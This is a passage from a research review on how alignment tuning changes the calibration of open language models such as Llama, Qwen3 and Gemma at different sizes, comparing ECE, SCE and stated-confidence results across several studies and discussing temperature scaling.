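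A short test also makes good calibration look worse than it is. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy in each bin differs slightly from the mean confidence by chance, and ECE counts differences in either direction as error. On 285 questions with ten bins, this alone would typically produce an ECE of 0.04 to 0.06, depending on how the answers are spread. Five of the six base models had ECEs between 0.040 and 0.066, so they may all have been almost perfectly calibrated, and their order means very little. Only the large Gemma base model, at 0.103, was clearly miscalibrated.

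Chance errors inflate ECE much less when a model is overconfident in every bin, because the errors partly cancel. All six models may therefore have lost somewhat more calibration in tuning than the table shows.

### The two Llamas on the full test

A much larger test of the same Llama models gives a different answer about size. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) used all 14,042 MMLU test questions to compare two ways of handling the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter. Some published studies put the space in the prompt and read the probability of a letter such as "D", while others leave it out and read the probability of a token that contains both the space and the letter.

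| Model | Base ECE, space in prompt | Tuned ECE, space in prompt | Added error | Base ECE, space with letter | Tuned ECE, space with letter | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.037 |

The larger Llama lost slightly more calibration than the smaller one with either method, by 0.008 and 0.004. With this many questions, the standard error of the difference between two losses is below 0.01, so it is reasonable to conclude that the two models lost about the same amount. The larger tuned model did worse relative to its ceiling, which is 1 minus accuracy. Its ECE was 22% of that ceiling with the space in the prompt and 28% without it, compared with 13% and 12% for the smaller model.

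The position of the space strongly affects the measured calibration loss. Moving it from the prompt to the letter cut the small base model's ECE by a factor of five but hardly changed the tuned version's, which doubled the error added by tuning. It also reversed which model had the higher ratio of tuned to base ECE. With the space in the prompt, tuning multiplied ECE by 1.6 in the small Llama and 2.7 in the large one. With the space attached to the letter, the factors were 7.5 and 4.2. Anyone reporting only the ratio could have concluded that larger models lose less calibration or more, depending on where the space was.

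The tuned models also had far lower ECEs than in the 2026 experiment, where the small Llama's was 0.167 and the large one's was 0.109. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large for the small model. The prompts differed too, since the earlier study also instructed tuned models to reply only in the form "Answer: X".

The two studies may also have scored different probabilities. *Mind the Gap* gives the formula for the chosen answer only. But its ECE for the tuned small Gemma model was 0.203, about half the later figure, although the model's accuracy was almost the same. A fully certain model with that accuracy would get a similar ECE, 0.213, if the calculation included all four options. If it did include all four, the ECEs need to be roughly doubled for comparison with the later ones, because a model's excess confidence in its chosen answer and the matching shortfall on the other three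 are averaged over four options. Doubling would still leave both tuned Llamas below their 2026 levels and would not change which size lost more.

*Mind the Gap* also covers five other multiple-choice tests, including ones on science and common misconceptions. On these, tuning raised or lowered the ECE of both Llamas by no more than about 0.02. Llama 3.1 seems to have lost little calibration at either size when the prompt specified exactly how to answer. The study did not include tuned versions of the larger Gemma or Qwen3 models, so it cannot confirm or refute the bigger differences in those families.

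Independent figures, available only for tuned models, resemble those of 2026. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects of 0.164 for Qwen3 8B, 0.237 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.129 for Llama 3 70B. The Qwen3 figure falls between those of the 4B and 30B models, as expected if ECE declines steadily with size. The Gemma figure is about as low as that of the 27B model, which would suggest that most of the decline occurs below 12B. Both patterns are uncertain because the prompts differ and averaging over subjects with few questions each raises ECE.

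Luo and colleagues also found that the ECE of tuned models fell with every increase in size on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without the ECE of the corresponding base models, this does not show how much calibration each size lost in tuning.

### When the model judges all four options

Option probabilities measure confidence that a model never states, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly, using P(True), a percentage and a choice among seven verbal ratings. For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. For the percentage, they took the whole number from 0 to 100 with the highest probability, after correcting for a bias toward shorter labels, rather than letting the model write one freely.

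This design weakens the accuracy confound because every model evaluates the same answers, exactly a quarter of which are correct. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0.75 whether it could answer 50% or 90% of the questions correctly.

The confound remains in part, because a model with more knowledge should be better at assigning high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. If a model assigned 1 to its top option and 0 to the rest, its ECE would still depend on how often that option was right. But the larger model would not score better simply for choosing well if it still assigned high confidence to every answer it was shown.

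The table gives ECE for the base model and for the tuned model with its template. The increase, in brackets, is calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 → 0.233 (+0.042) | 0.348 → 0.513 (+0.165) | 0.316 → 0.441 (+0.125) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 → 0.113 (+0.086) | 0.173 → 0.414 (+0.240) | 0.274 → 0.451 (+0.177) |
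| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 → 0.214 (+0.050) | 0.454 → 0.654 (+0.200) | 0.412 → 0.544 (+0.132) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 → 0.194 (+0.061) | 0.404 → 0.676 (+0.272) | 0.359 → 0.567 (+0.208) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 → 0.655 (+0.634) | 0.456 → 0.713 (+0.257) | 0.345 → 0.548 (+0.203) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 → 0.318 (+0.275) | 0.521 → 0.677 (+0.156) | 0.336 → 0.456 (+0.120) |

In Llama and Qwen3, the larger model lost more calibration on all three measures, the opposite of the result from option probabilities. In Gemma, the larger model still lost less on all three. The small Gemma model's P(True) was very well calibrated before tuning and very poorly calibrated after it, and the ECE of its stated percentages came close to 0.75, the value for a model that assigns 100% to all four options.

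In the two families where the larger model lost more, it had started out better calibrated on every measure and lost some or all of that advantage in tuning. On P(True), the larger models kept part of their lead. With verbal ratings, the larger tuned models ended up slightly worse than the smaller ones, and the same happened to Qwen3 with percentages. The larger loss therefore usually left the two sizes closer together, but it did not always leave the larger model worse calibrated.

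The size that lost more calibration is the same under the Brier score in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is Llama with percentages, where the score rose by 0.133 in the small model and 0.110 in the large one.

Some of the differences are too small to rely on. For a related comparison of two prompts, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether differences in ECE were significant by repeatedly resampling the questions. On MMLU, differences of 0.045 and above were significant, while those of 0.025 and below were not. Each of those tests compared two ECEs for one model, whereas a difference between two losses involves four ECEs and so needs to be larger to be significant. The 0.01 difference between the Qwen3 models on P(True) is therefore not evidence of a real difference, and the 0.04 difference between the Llama models is doubtful. The differences of 0.05 to 0.08 for percentages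 and verbal ratings are more substantial, but a single set of perhaps 285 questions can't establish them firmly. Gemma's 0.36 difference on P(True) is beyond doubt.

### Whose answer is it?

In the tuned models' usual condition, the answer appears in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the user then asks how confident the model is in "your answer". In a comparison version, otherwise essentially the same, the user supplies both the question and the answer. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 on percentages and 27 on verbal ratings. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively.

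Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. If sycophancy were the main cause, the models should have been more confident in the user's answers. The bias also affects the sum of a model's confidences in the four options, which should be 100% because only one can be right. Averaged over the models, the sum ranged from roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared to come from the model.

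The framing affects which size loses more calibration. The next table shows the larger model's added ECE minus the smaller model's, so a positive number means the larger model lost more. These differences are again calculated from the published figures.

| Family and measure | Tuned, no template | Template, model's own answer | Template, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, P(True) | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
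| Llama 3.1, percentage | −0.26 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1, verbal rating | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3, P(True) | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3, percentage | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3, verbal rating | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3, P(True) | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Gemma 3, percentage | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 3, verbal rating | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The effect of model size was consistent only in Gemma. The larger Llama lost more calibration than the smaller one with the chat template but less without it. For percentages, this reversal occurred because removing the template raised the small tuned model's ECE from 0.51 to 0.65 and lowered the large one's from 0.41 to 0.21. The larger Qwen3 model lost more calibration when the answer appeared to be its own, but less on P(True) and percentages when the answer came from the user.

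The middle column is closest to ordinary use, since people talk to these models through a template and ask them about their own answers. But three of the four answers are wrong by design, and the experimenters put them in the assistant's turn whether or not the model would have chosen them. The averages therefore don't isolate the model's confidence in the answer it would pick, which is what a user gets by asking a chatbot how sure it is.

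The ownership bias also has no clear relation to size on MMLU. It raised ECE more in the larger model in five of nine comparisons and more in the smaller one in the other four. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect was smaller in the larger model in eight of nine comparisons, and it nearly vanished in the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models. These larger models may have solved so many of the problems that high confidence was justified under either framing.

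The bias also appears beyond models of this size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a higher ECE on MMLU when the answer appeared to be its own, by 0.077 on P(True), 0.087 on percentages and 0.113 on verbal ratings. OpenAI has not released a base version of that model, so its calibration loss from tuning is unknown.

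## Seven open models ranked by calibration loss, and the effect of the training recipe

Developers may tune the sizes of a model family differently, so a difference between a small and a large model need not come from size. An earlier comparison of base and tuned models shows how much other factors can matter. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) tested seven open models on five multiple-choice benchmarks: school science (ARC-Easy), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), medical exams (MedMCQA) and MMLU, which they split into humanities and science. The prompts contained no solved examples.

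They extracted confidence in three ways. The first adds up the model's scores for all the tokens in each possible answer. The second uses only the lowest token score in each answer, because MMLU options often share most of their text, such as four masses that differ only in the exponent. The third shows the model lettered options and uses the score of each letter, which is the option probability used in the previous comparisons.

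Whether tuning harmed calibration depended on the scoring method. With summed scores, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions and OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) family of fully open models, on HellaSwag. In the same cases, a different error measure, static calibration error (SCE), rose or barely changed. With the lowest token score, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two benchmarks. With answer letters, SCE rose for every model on every benchmark.

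### An error measure that counts every option

ECE, as Oh and Hwang use it, looks at the option the model chose. SCE, which Nixon and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks at the probability of every option and keeps the options apart:

$$\text{SCE} = \sum_{k,\,m}\frac{n_{km}}{nK}\,\bigl|\,p_{km} - f_{km}\,\bigr|$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, $n$ the number of questions, and $n_{km}$ the number of questions on which option $k$ received a probability in bin $m$. On those questions, $p_{km}$ is the average probability of option $k$ and $f_{km}$ is how often option $k$ was correct.

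Measuring calibration separately for each option exposes errors that cancel in ECE. Suppose a model always has 0.7 confidence in its choice. It picks A on half the questions and is right on 50% of them, and picks B on the other half and is right on 90%. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, but SCE includes a gap of 0.2 for each letter.

However, SCE is still confounded by accuracy. For a model that is fully certain of every answer on a four-option test, SCE is half the error rate, so it falls as accuracy rises.

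Oh and Hwang chose SCE because it had risen consistently after tuning in their tests with summed scores. They also call its combination with answer letters a stricter test because it takes in the confidence of all options, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But the consistent harm in the final results is less convincing because they chose the measure for showing that pattern.

### What the ranking says about size

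Oh and Hwang ranked the models by the percentage change in SCE from the base to the tuned version, using answer letters. The model ranked 1 had the largest increase.

| Model | ARC-Easy, PIQA and both parts of MMLU | HellaSwag | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
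| Qwen2 72B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Parameter count cannot explain the spread among the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which range from rank 1 to rank 6. Size may still help, because the two models with at least 70 billion parameters take the bottom two places in the first column, and a random ordering would put them there only one time in 21. But the step from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, a change of generation at almost the same size, moves a model down two places in that column, as many as the step from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B.

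The two Llama 3 models are the only pair from one family. The larger one had the smaller relative increase in calibration error on ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and both parts of MMLU, and the larger increase on MedMCQA. This is weak evidence that larger models lose less calibration. Ranks do not show how far apart the models were, and a percentage change depends heavily on the base model's error. He and colleagues found solved examples especially helpful to large base models, so leaving out the examples may also have raised those models' errors and made the later increases look small.

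Oh and Hwang attribute the ranking mainly to the data and algorithms used in alignment tuning, because the order hardly changes between tasks and they see no major structural differences between the models. The spread among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models partly supports this explanation. But an effect of size would also produce a stable order, and the models differ in their pre-training too. Testing the recipe itself would require tuning one base model in several ways, as Zhu and colleagues did when they varied the tuning data and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters.

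### Do the sizes of a family share a recipe?

The developers of the three model families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested describe their tuning methods in technical reports. The main complication is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student may train on text the teacher generated or learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

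Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) describes two recipes. The largest model and the 32-billion-parameter one went through four stages of training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. The smaller models were instead distilled from those two, at least in their original releases. They include the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, so that pair shares a recipe. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models do not share one, although they seem close in size.

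Google's Gemma 3 report (2025) describes the same general tuning process for all sizes, with distillation from a large tuned teacher followed by reinforcement learning. Google also used distillation in pre-training, so even the base models learned from a teacher's probabilities. The 4-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and the 27-billion one on 14 trillion. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes repeated rounds of instruction tuning and DPO, with the 405-billion-parameter model used to help improve the smaller ones.

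All three pairs in that experiment thus had broadly similar recipes at both sizes, so a large difference in method is unlikely to explain the results. But distillation could still create a size effect. A teacher model that is more accurate than its students can justifiably be more confident. If students of different sizes copy its confidence equally well, the smaller one will appear to have lost more calibration only because it is right less often. The two tuned Qwen3 models fit this pattern, with about the same mean confidence at different accuracies. However, overtraining could also push both models to near-certainty, so the match does not establish distillation as the cause.

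Differences in training recipe could also hide an effect of size. If small models are more prone to overconfidence, but only the large ones go through a training stage that damages calibration, the two effects could cancel out.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the recipe matters at a fixed size. It compares three ways of further training one tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same collection of mathematics problems. One version imitated correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Another wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

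They tested whether each model was more confident, before any reasoning, on problems it went on to solve. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The starting model scored 0.59, the version that matched the teacher's probabilities 0.64, and the imitator 0.53. The reinforcement-learning version scored 0.32, so it tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail.

The versions ranked differently on confidence in finished solutions. Voting among only the most confident tenth of solutions, instead of all of them, raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the accuracy of the version that matched the teacher's probabilities from 58.5% to 53.5%. Li and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their results can't be converted into a calibration loss. But the results show that a family with distilled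 small models and reinforcement-trained large ones could have large differences in confidence that aren't caused by parameter count.

### The same tuning data at different sizes

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by doing the tuning themselves. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on the same public instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU translated into 42 languages.

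| Model | Base ECE | ECE after OpenHermes data | ECE after Tülu 3 data | Accuracy, base | Accuracy after OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 35.4% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 43.1% | 43.9% |

Gemma, the smallest model, lost by far the most calibration. Accuracy cannot be the reason in this case, because Gemma and Mistral were equally accurate after training on OpenHermes, yet Gemma's ECE was six times higher. On a harder test in 29 languages, with up to ten options per question, Gemma again lost the most with both training datasets, while Mistral's ECE fell slightly.

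But the three models come from three families, so the result may reflect Gemma more than small models in general. Mistral 7B lost less calibration than the slightly larger Llama on both tests. The training also differed between models, because the researchers searched for a suitable learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters.

Adding label smoothing to the training recipe removed most of the difference in calibration loss between smaller and larger models. In ordinary instruction tuning, the training target gives the next token in the example response a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and spreads the remainder over the whole vocabulary, which penalises extreme confidence. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, Gemma's ECE after OpenHermes was 0.044, compared with 0.317 without smoothing, and was lower than before tuning. Mistral's was 0.043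 and Llama's 0.032. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, argues that size should have the opposite effect. A model computes its token probabilities from an internal vector, which has fewer entries in small models. The paper proves an upper limit on how concentrated the probabilities can become, and this limit is tighter when the vector has fewer entries or the vocabulary is larger. Small models with large vocabularies should therefore become overconfident less easily. As evidence, the researchers tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, and label smoothing helped the smaller ones less. They take this to mean that the small models had less overconfidence to correct.

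The theorem does not reliably predict calibration loss, though. It concerns probability spread over the whole vocabulary, and how strongly it applies depends on how large the model's scores can get. To give one token 99% of the probability in a vocabulary of 128,000, with the rest shared equally, a model needs to score it about 16 points above the others on a logarithmic scale. Whether a small model can do that has to be measured. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary about twice that size and still became badly overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a design feature that limits extreme scores. Gemma 3 4B reached a mean confidence of almost 1 in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

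### More pairs, down to one billion parameters

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested the widest set of small models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They studied whether models are unsure about the same questions as people, using 15 base models and their tuned versions, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, including four sizes of Falcon 3 and three of Llama 3.

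Alignment tuning significantly worsened calibration on many of the study's measures, using about 420 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose with parameter count, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71 on the factual tests. Model size had no consistent relation to how closely a model's uncertainty resembled people's. The study reports no trend with size, in either direction, for the calibration lost in tuning.

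Among the exceptions they single out, three tuned models were much worse calibrated than most others on nearly every measure: Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the first version of Mistral 7B. The first two are among the smallest models tested, but Mistral 7B is not, and the 1-billion-parameter Falcon is not one of the three. When confidence came from the answer options alone, the tuned Llama 2 models were badly calibrated at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, some measures of confidence were better calibrated after tuning.

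Comparing Qwen3 8B and 14B gives a closer look at the effect of size, because Alibaba distilled both models in the same way. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both before and after tuning on more than 22,000 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's answer, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

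| Questions and model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Tuned accuracy | Added error | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets, 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 37.9% | 0.358 | 64% |
| Both sets, 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 43.4% | 0.305 | 66% |
| PopQA, 8B | 0.041 | 0.268 | 43.8% | 0.227 | 48% |
| PopQA, 14B | 0.038 | 0.251 | 49.2% | 0.213 | 49% |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.034 | 0.215 | 61.1% | 0.181 | 55% |
| TriviaQA, 14B | 0.029 | 0.198 | 66.8% | 0.169 | 60% |

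The tuned 8B model cannot have been right 37.9% of the time overall if it was right 43.8% and 61.1% of the time on the two parts. The combined and separate results must come from different runs or different scoring, so the exact values are not very reliable.

In both sets of results, however, the larger model lost slightly less calibration in absolute terms and ended slightly nearer its error ceiling, so its higher accuracy can account for its advantage. A larger share of its wrong answers also had a confidence of at least 0.95. In the combined results, the share was 16% for the tuned 14B model and 13% for the 8B model. In the separate results, added together, the shares were 12% and 9%. A user who accepted only high-confidence answers would therefore have caught a smaller share of the larger model's mistakes.

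### Public checkpoints after each stage

The effects of size and recipe are best separated in a model family whose developer publishes a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage of tuning, as Ai2 does with Tülu 3. These models start from Llama 3.1 and go through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) notes that checkpoints are available after each of these stages at every size.

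*The Alignment Paradox* follows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through the whole sequence. Its near-certain wrong answers rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. The model also became near-certain of many more right answers, so the share of errors is more informative than the count. Among answers with at least 0.95 confidence, about 4% were wrong in the base model, then 8%, 12% and 13% after each later stage. A well-calibrated model would get at most 5% of such answers wrong. Each stage worsened calibration, so comparing two sizes in a family would be unfair if one stopped after DPO and the other continued.

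Ai2's OLMo 2 family offers more sizes, but the recipe still changes with size. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, from the base model through instruction tuning and DPO to the final version. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models share a set of 939,344 instruction prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), while the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models used a later set of 866,138, with some prompts removed and some answers selected by majority vote. The developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), adds that they chose the training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model separately and changed its reinforcement learning algorithm.

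The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are therefore the best-matched pair, but the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. The 1- and 32-billion-parameter models differ much more in size and share their instruction data, so their checkpoints after instruction tuning would be the most useful to compare.

Calibration researchers have so far used these families mainly to test ways of restoring calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) both use the DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which the later paper describes as notably overconfident. Both papers test only one size from each family, so neither can show whether a larger OLMo or Tülu model would have lost less calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise compared a base model with its instruction-tuned and DPO versions at only one size,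 Mistral 7B.

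## Small tuned models whose stated confidence stays the same as accuracy rises

Larger tuned models often have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than smaller ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) suggests that this happens with stated confidence because small and large models give roughly the same numbers, but the large ones are right more often. The study includes only instruction-tuned models, so it can explain why tuned models differ in ECE but can't measure how much calibration any of them lost in tuning.

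### Eleven models on a laptop

Shen tested Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion, and a Llama series made up of Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Shen ran them all on a MacBook in quantised form, which stores parameters at lower precision to save memory.

Each model answered 1,271 test questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and 617 from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen kept another 200 questions from each set to fit corrections. Shen prompted the models for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, such as "B, 90".

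Shen first shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA, because the correct answer was A in all 817 questions and a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After the shuffle, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

Ten of the models almost always gave a usable confidence. The 1-billion-parameter Llama did so only 72% of the time, and its ECE leaves out the other answers, so its results are less reliable.

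### Accuracy climbs toward a fixed level

Accuracy rose with every increase in model size in all three families and on both tests, and ECE generally fell. Median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose toward a fixed confidence level, and that the larger models were no more cautious.

If a model gave every answer the same confidence, and that confidence was above its accuracy, each extra percentage point of accuracy would lower ECE by 0.01. Gemma 3 comes closest to this pattern.

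| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.94 |
| ARC, Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.95 |
| ARC, Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 1B | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.93 |

From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, accuracy on ARC rose by 63.7 points and ECE fell by 61.9. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 43.4 points and ECE fell by 41.3. The last column is roughly the mean confidence of an overconfident model, and it hardly changes with size.

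On ARC, the larger Gemma's ECE was a tenth of the smaller one's, but its confidence was no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Shen also reports AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.516 and the 12-billion one scored 0.509.

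Besides being more accurate, the larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC on TruthfulQA rose with each increase in model size, from 0.477 to 0.629, and the largest model reached 0.655 on ARC, though these scores are still low.

Confidence was not equally steady in every family. Qwen's accuracy on ARC rose from 66.5% to 75.0% between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but its ECE also rose slightly, from 0.210 to 0.229. With fixed confidence, ECE should have fallen by 0.085, so the larger model must have been more confident. In Llama, accuracy plus ECE rose between 3 and 8 billion parameters, from 0.88 to 0.92 on ARC and from 0.84 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA. The larger Llama was probably more confident too, with ECE falling only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The range of 0.80 to 1.00 for the median is wide enough to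 include these differences.

### The same explanation in other experiments

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had already found that higher accuracy lowered ECE within a single model. GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 on the GSM8K mathematics problems when it gave only an answer and a confidence. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, accuracy reached 93.6% and ECE fell to 0.064. But GPT-4 then gave every answer 100% confidence, so AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.5.

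High, nearly constant confidence is common in small tuned models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven of them 524 trivia questions. On average, they stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers.

Token probabilities can improve with model size much more than stated confidence does. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on clear and degraded photographs of food. The AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.80 with 2 billion parameters to 0.98 with 7 billion, while the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. Extending Shen's explanation to option probabilities would therefore require separate evidence.

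If accuracy drives the improvement, ECE should stop falling where accuracy has little room to rise. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, LifeEval, that comes close to this condition. LifeEval gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is correct to within a given number of years, from 1 to 20. Because lifespans vary, even ideal guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time.

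From the 8- to the 70-billion-parameter tuned Llama 3.1, accuracy on LifeEval rose from 48.4% to 53.5%, but mean stated confidence rose more, from 59.9% to 72.0%. The larger model was therefore more overconfident, and ECE rose from 0.142 to 0.185.

A larger model is sometimes less confident than smaller ones. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, trained three sizes of Llama 2 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average confidence was about 99% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and about 90% for the 70-billion one, which was the most accurate, at 91%. These models are classifiers, so the result may not apply to alignment-tuned chat models.

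### Temperature scaling and the effect of the task

Temperature scaling is the adjustment with which Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their RLHF models. Guo and colleagues had introduced it as a calibration method and found it surprisingly effective. In one image classifier, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues applied the temperature $T$ to the probabilities of all the options. A stated confidence is only one number, so Shen applies the temperature to its odds:

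$$\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat{c}$ the corrected one. A temperature above 1 moves confidence toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Working with odds matters because treating stated probabilities as raw model scores flattens them before the temperature has any effect, as Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) show in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*. In one example, this gave an overconfident model a best temperature of 0.31, even though a temperature below 1 normally indicates underconfidence.

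For each model and test, Shen chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the 200 calibration questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 on ARC's science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, so a stated confidence of 0.90 became 0.91 on ARC but 0.56 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

Shen takes this as evidence that the amount of correction needed depends on the task as well as the model. The task probably matters largely because it changes accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B got 87.9% right on ARC and 69.2% on TruthfulQA, so a similar level of confidence was nearly appropriate on ARC and much too high on TruthfulQA. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested twelve models and found an even larger contrast between tasks. The large models had an ECE near zero on medical exam questions, but on SimpleQA, a test of short factual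 questions, every model's ECE was between 0.49 and 0.84.

Size matters at least as much as the choice of test in Shen's results. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy differed by 19 points between tests, while accuracy on ARC differed by 58 points between the smallest and largest Qwen. A further experiment covered the 14 combinations of model and test whose best temperature was below the allowed maximum of 100. Mean ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for all 14, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each combination. A temperature that suits one model size therefore may not suit another, even on the same test.

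The temperatures are a rough guide to overconfidence. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite odds, so the calculation must cap it just below 1. At a temperature of 8.94, a cap of 0.99 gives a corrected confidence of 0.63, and a cap of 0.999999 gives 0.82. The best temperature may therefore depend heavily on how often a model states 100% confidence.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

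Temperature scaling fails completely for some of the smallest models. If a stated confidence is above 0.5, its odds are above 1, and they stay above 1 at any temperature. The corrected confidence therefore stays above 0.5. If every confidence is above 0.5 and the model is right less than half the time, it follows that

$$\text{ECE} > 0.5 - \text{accuracy}$$

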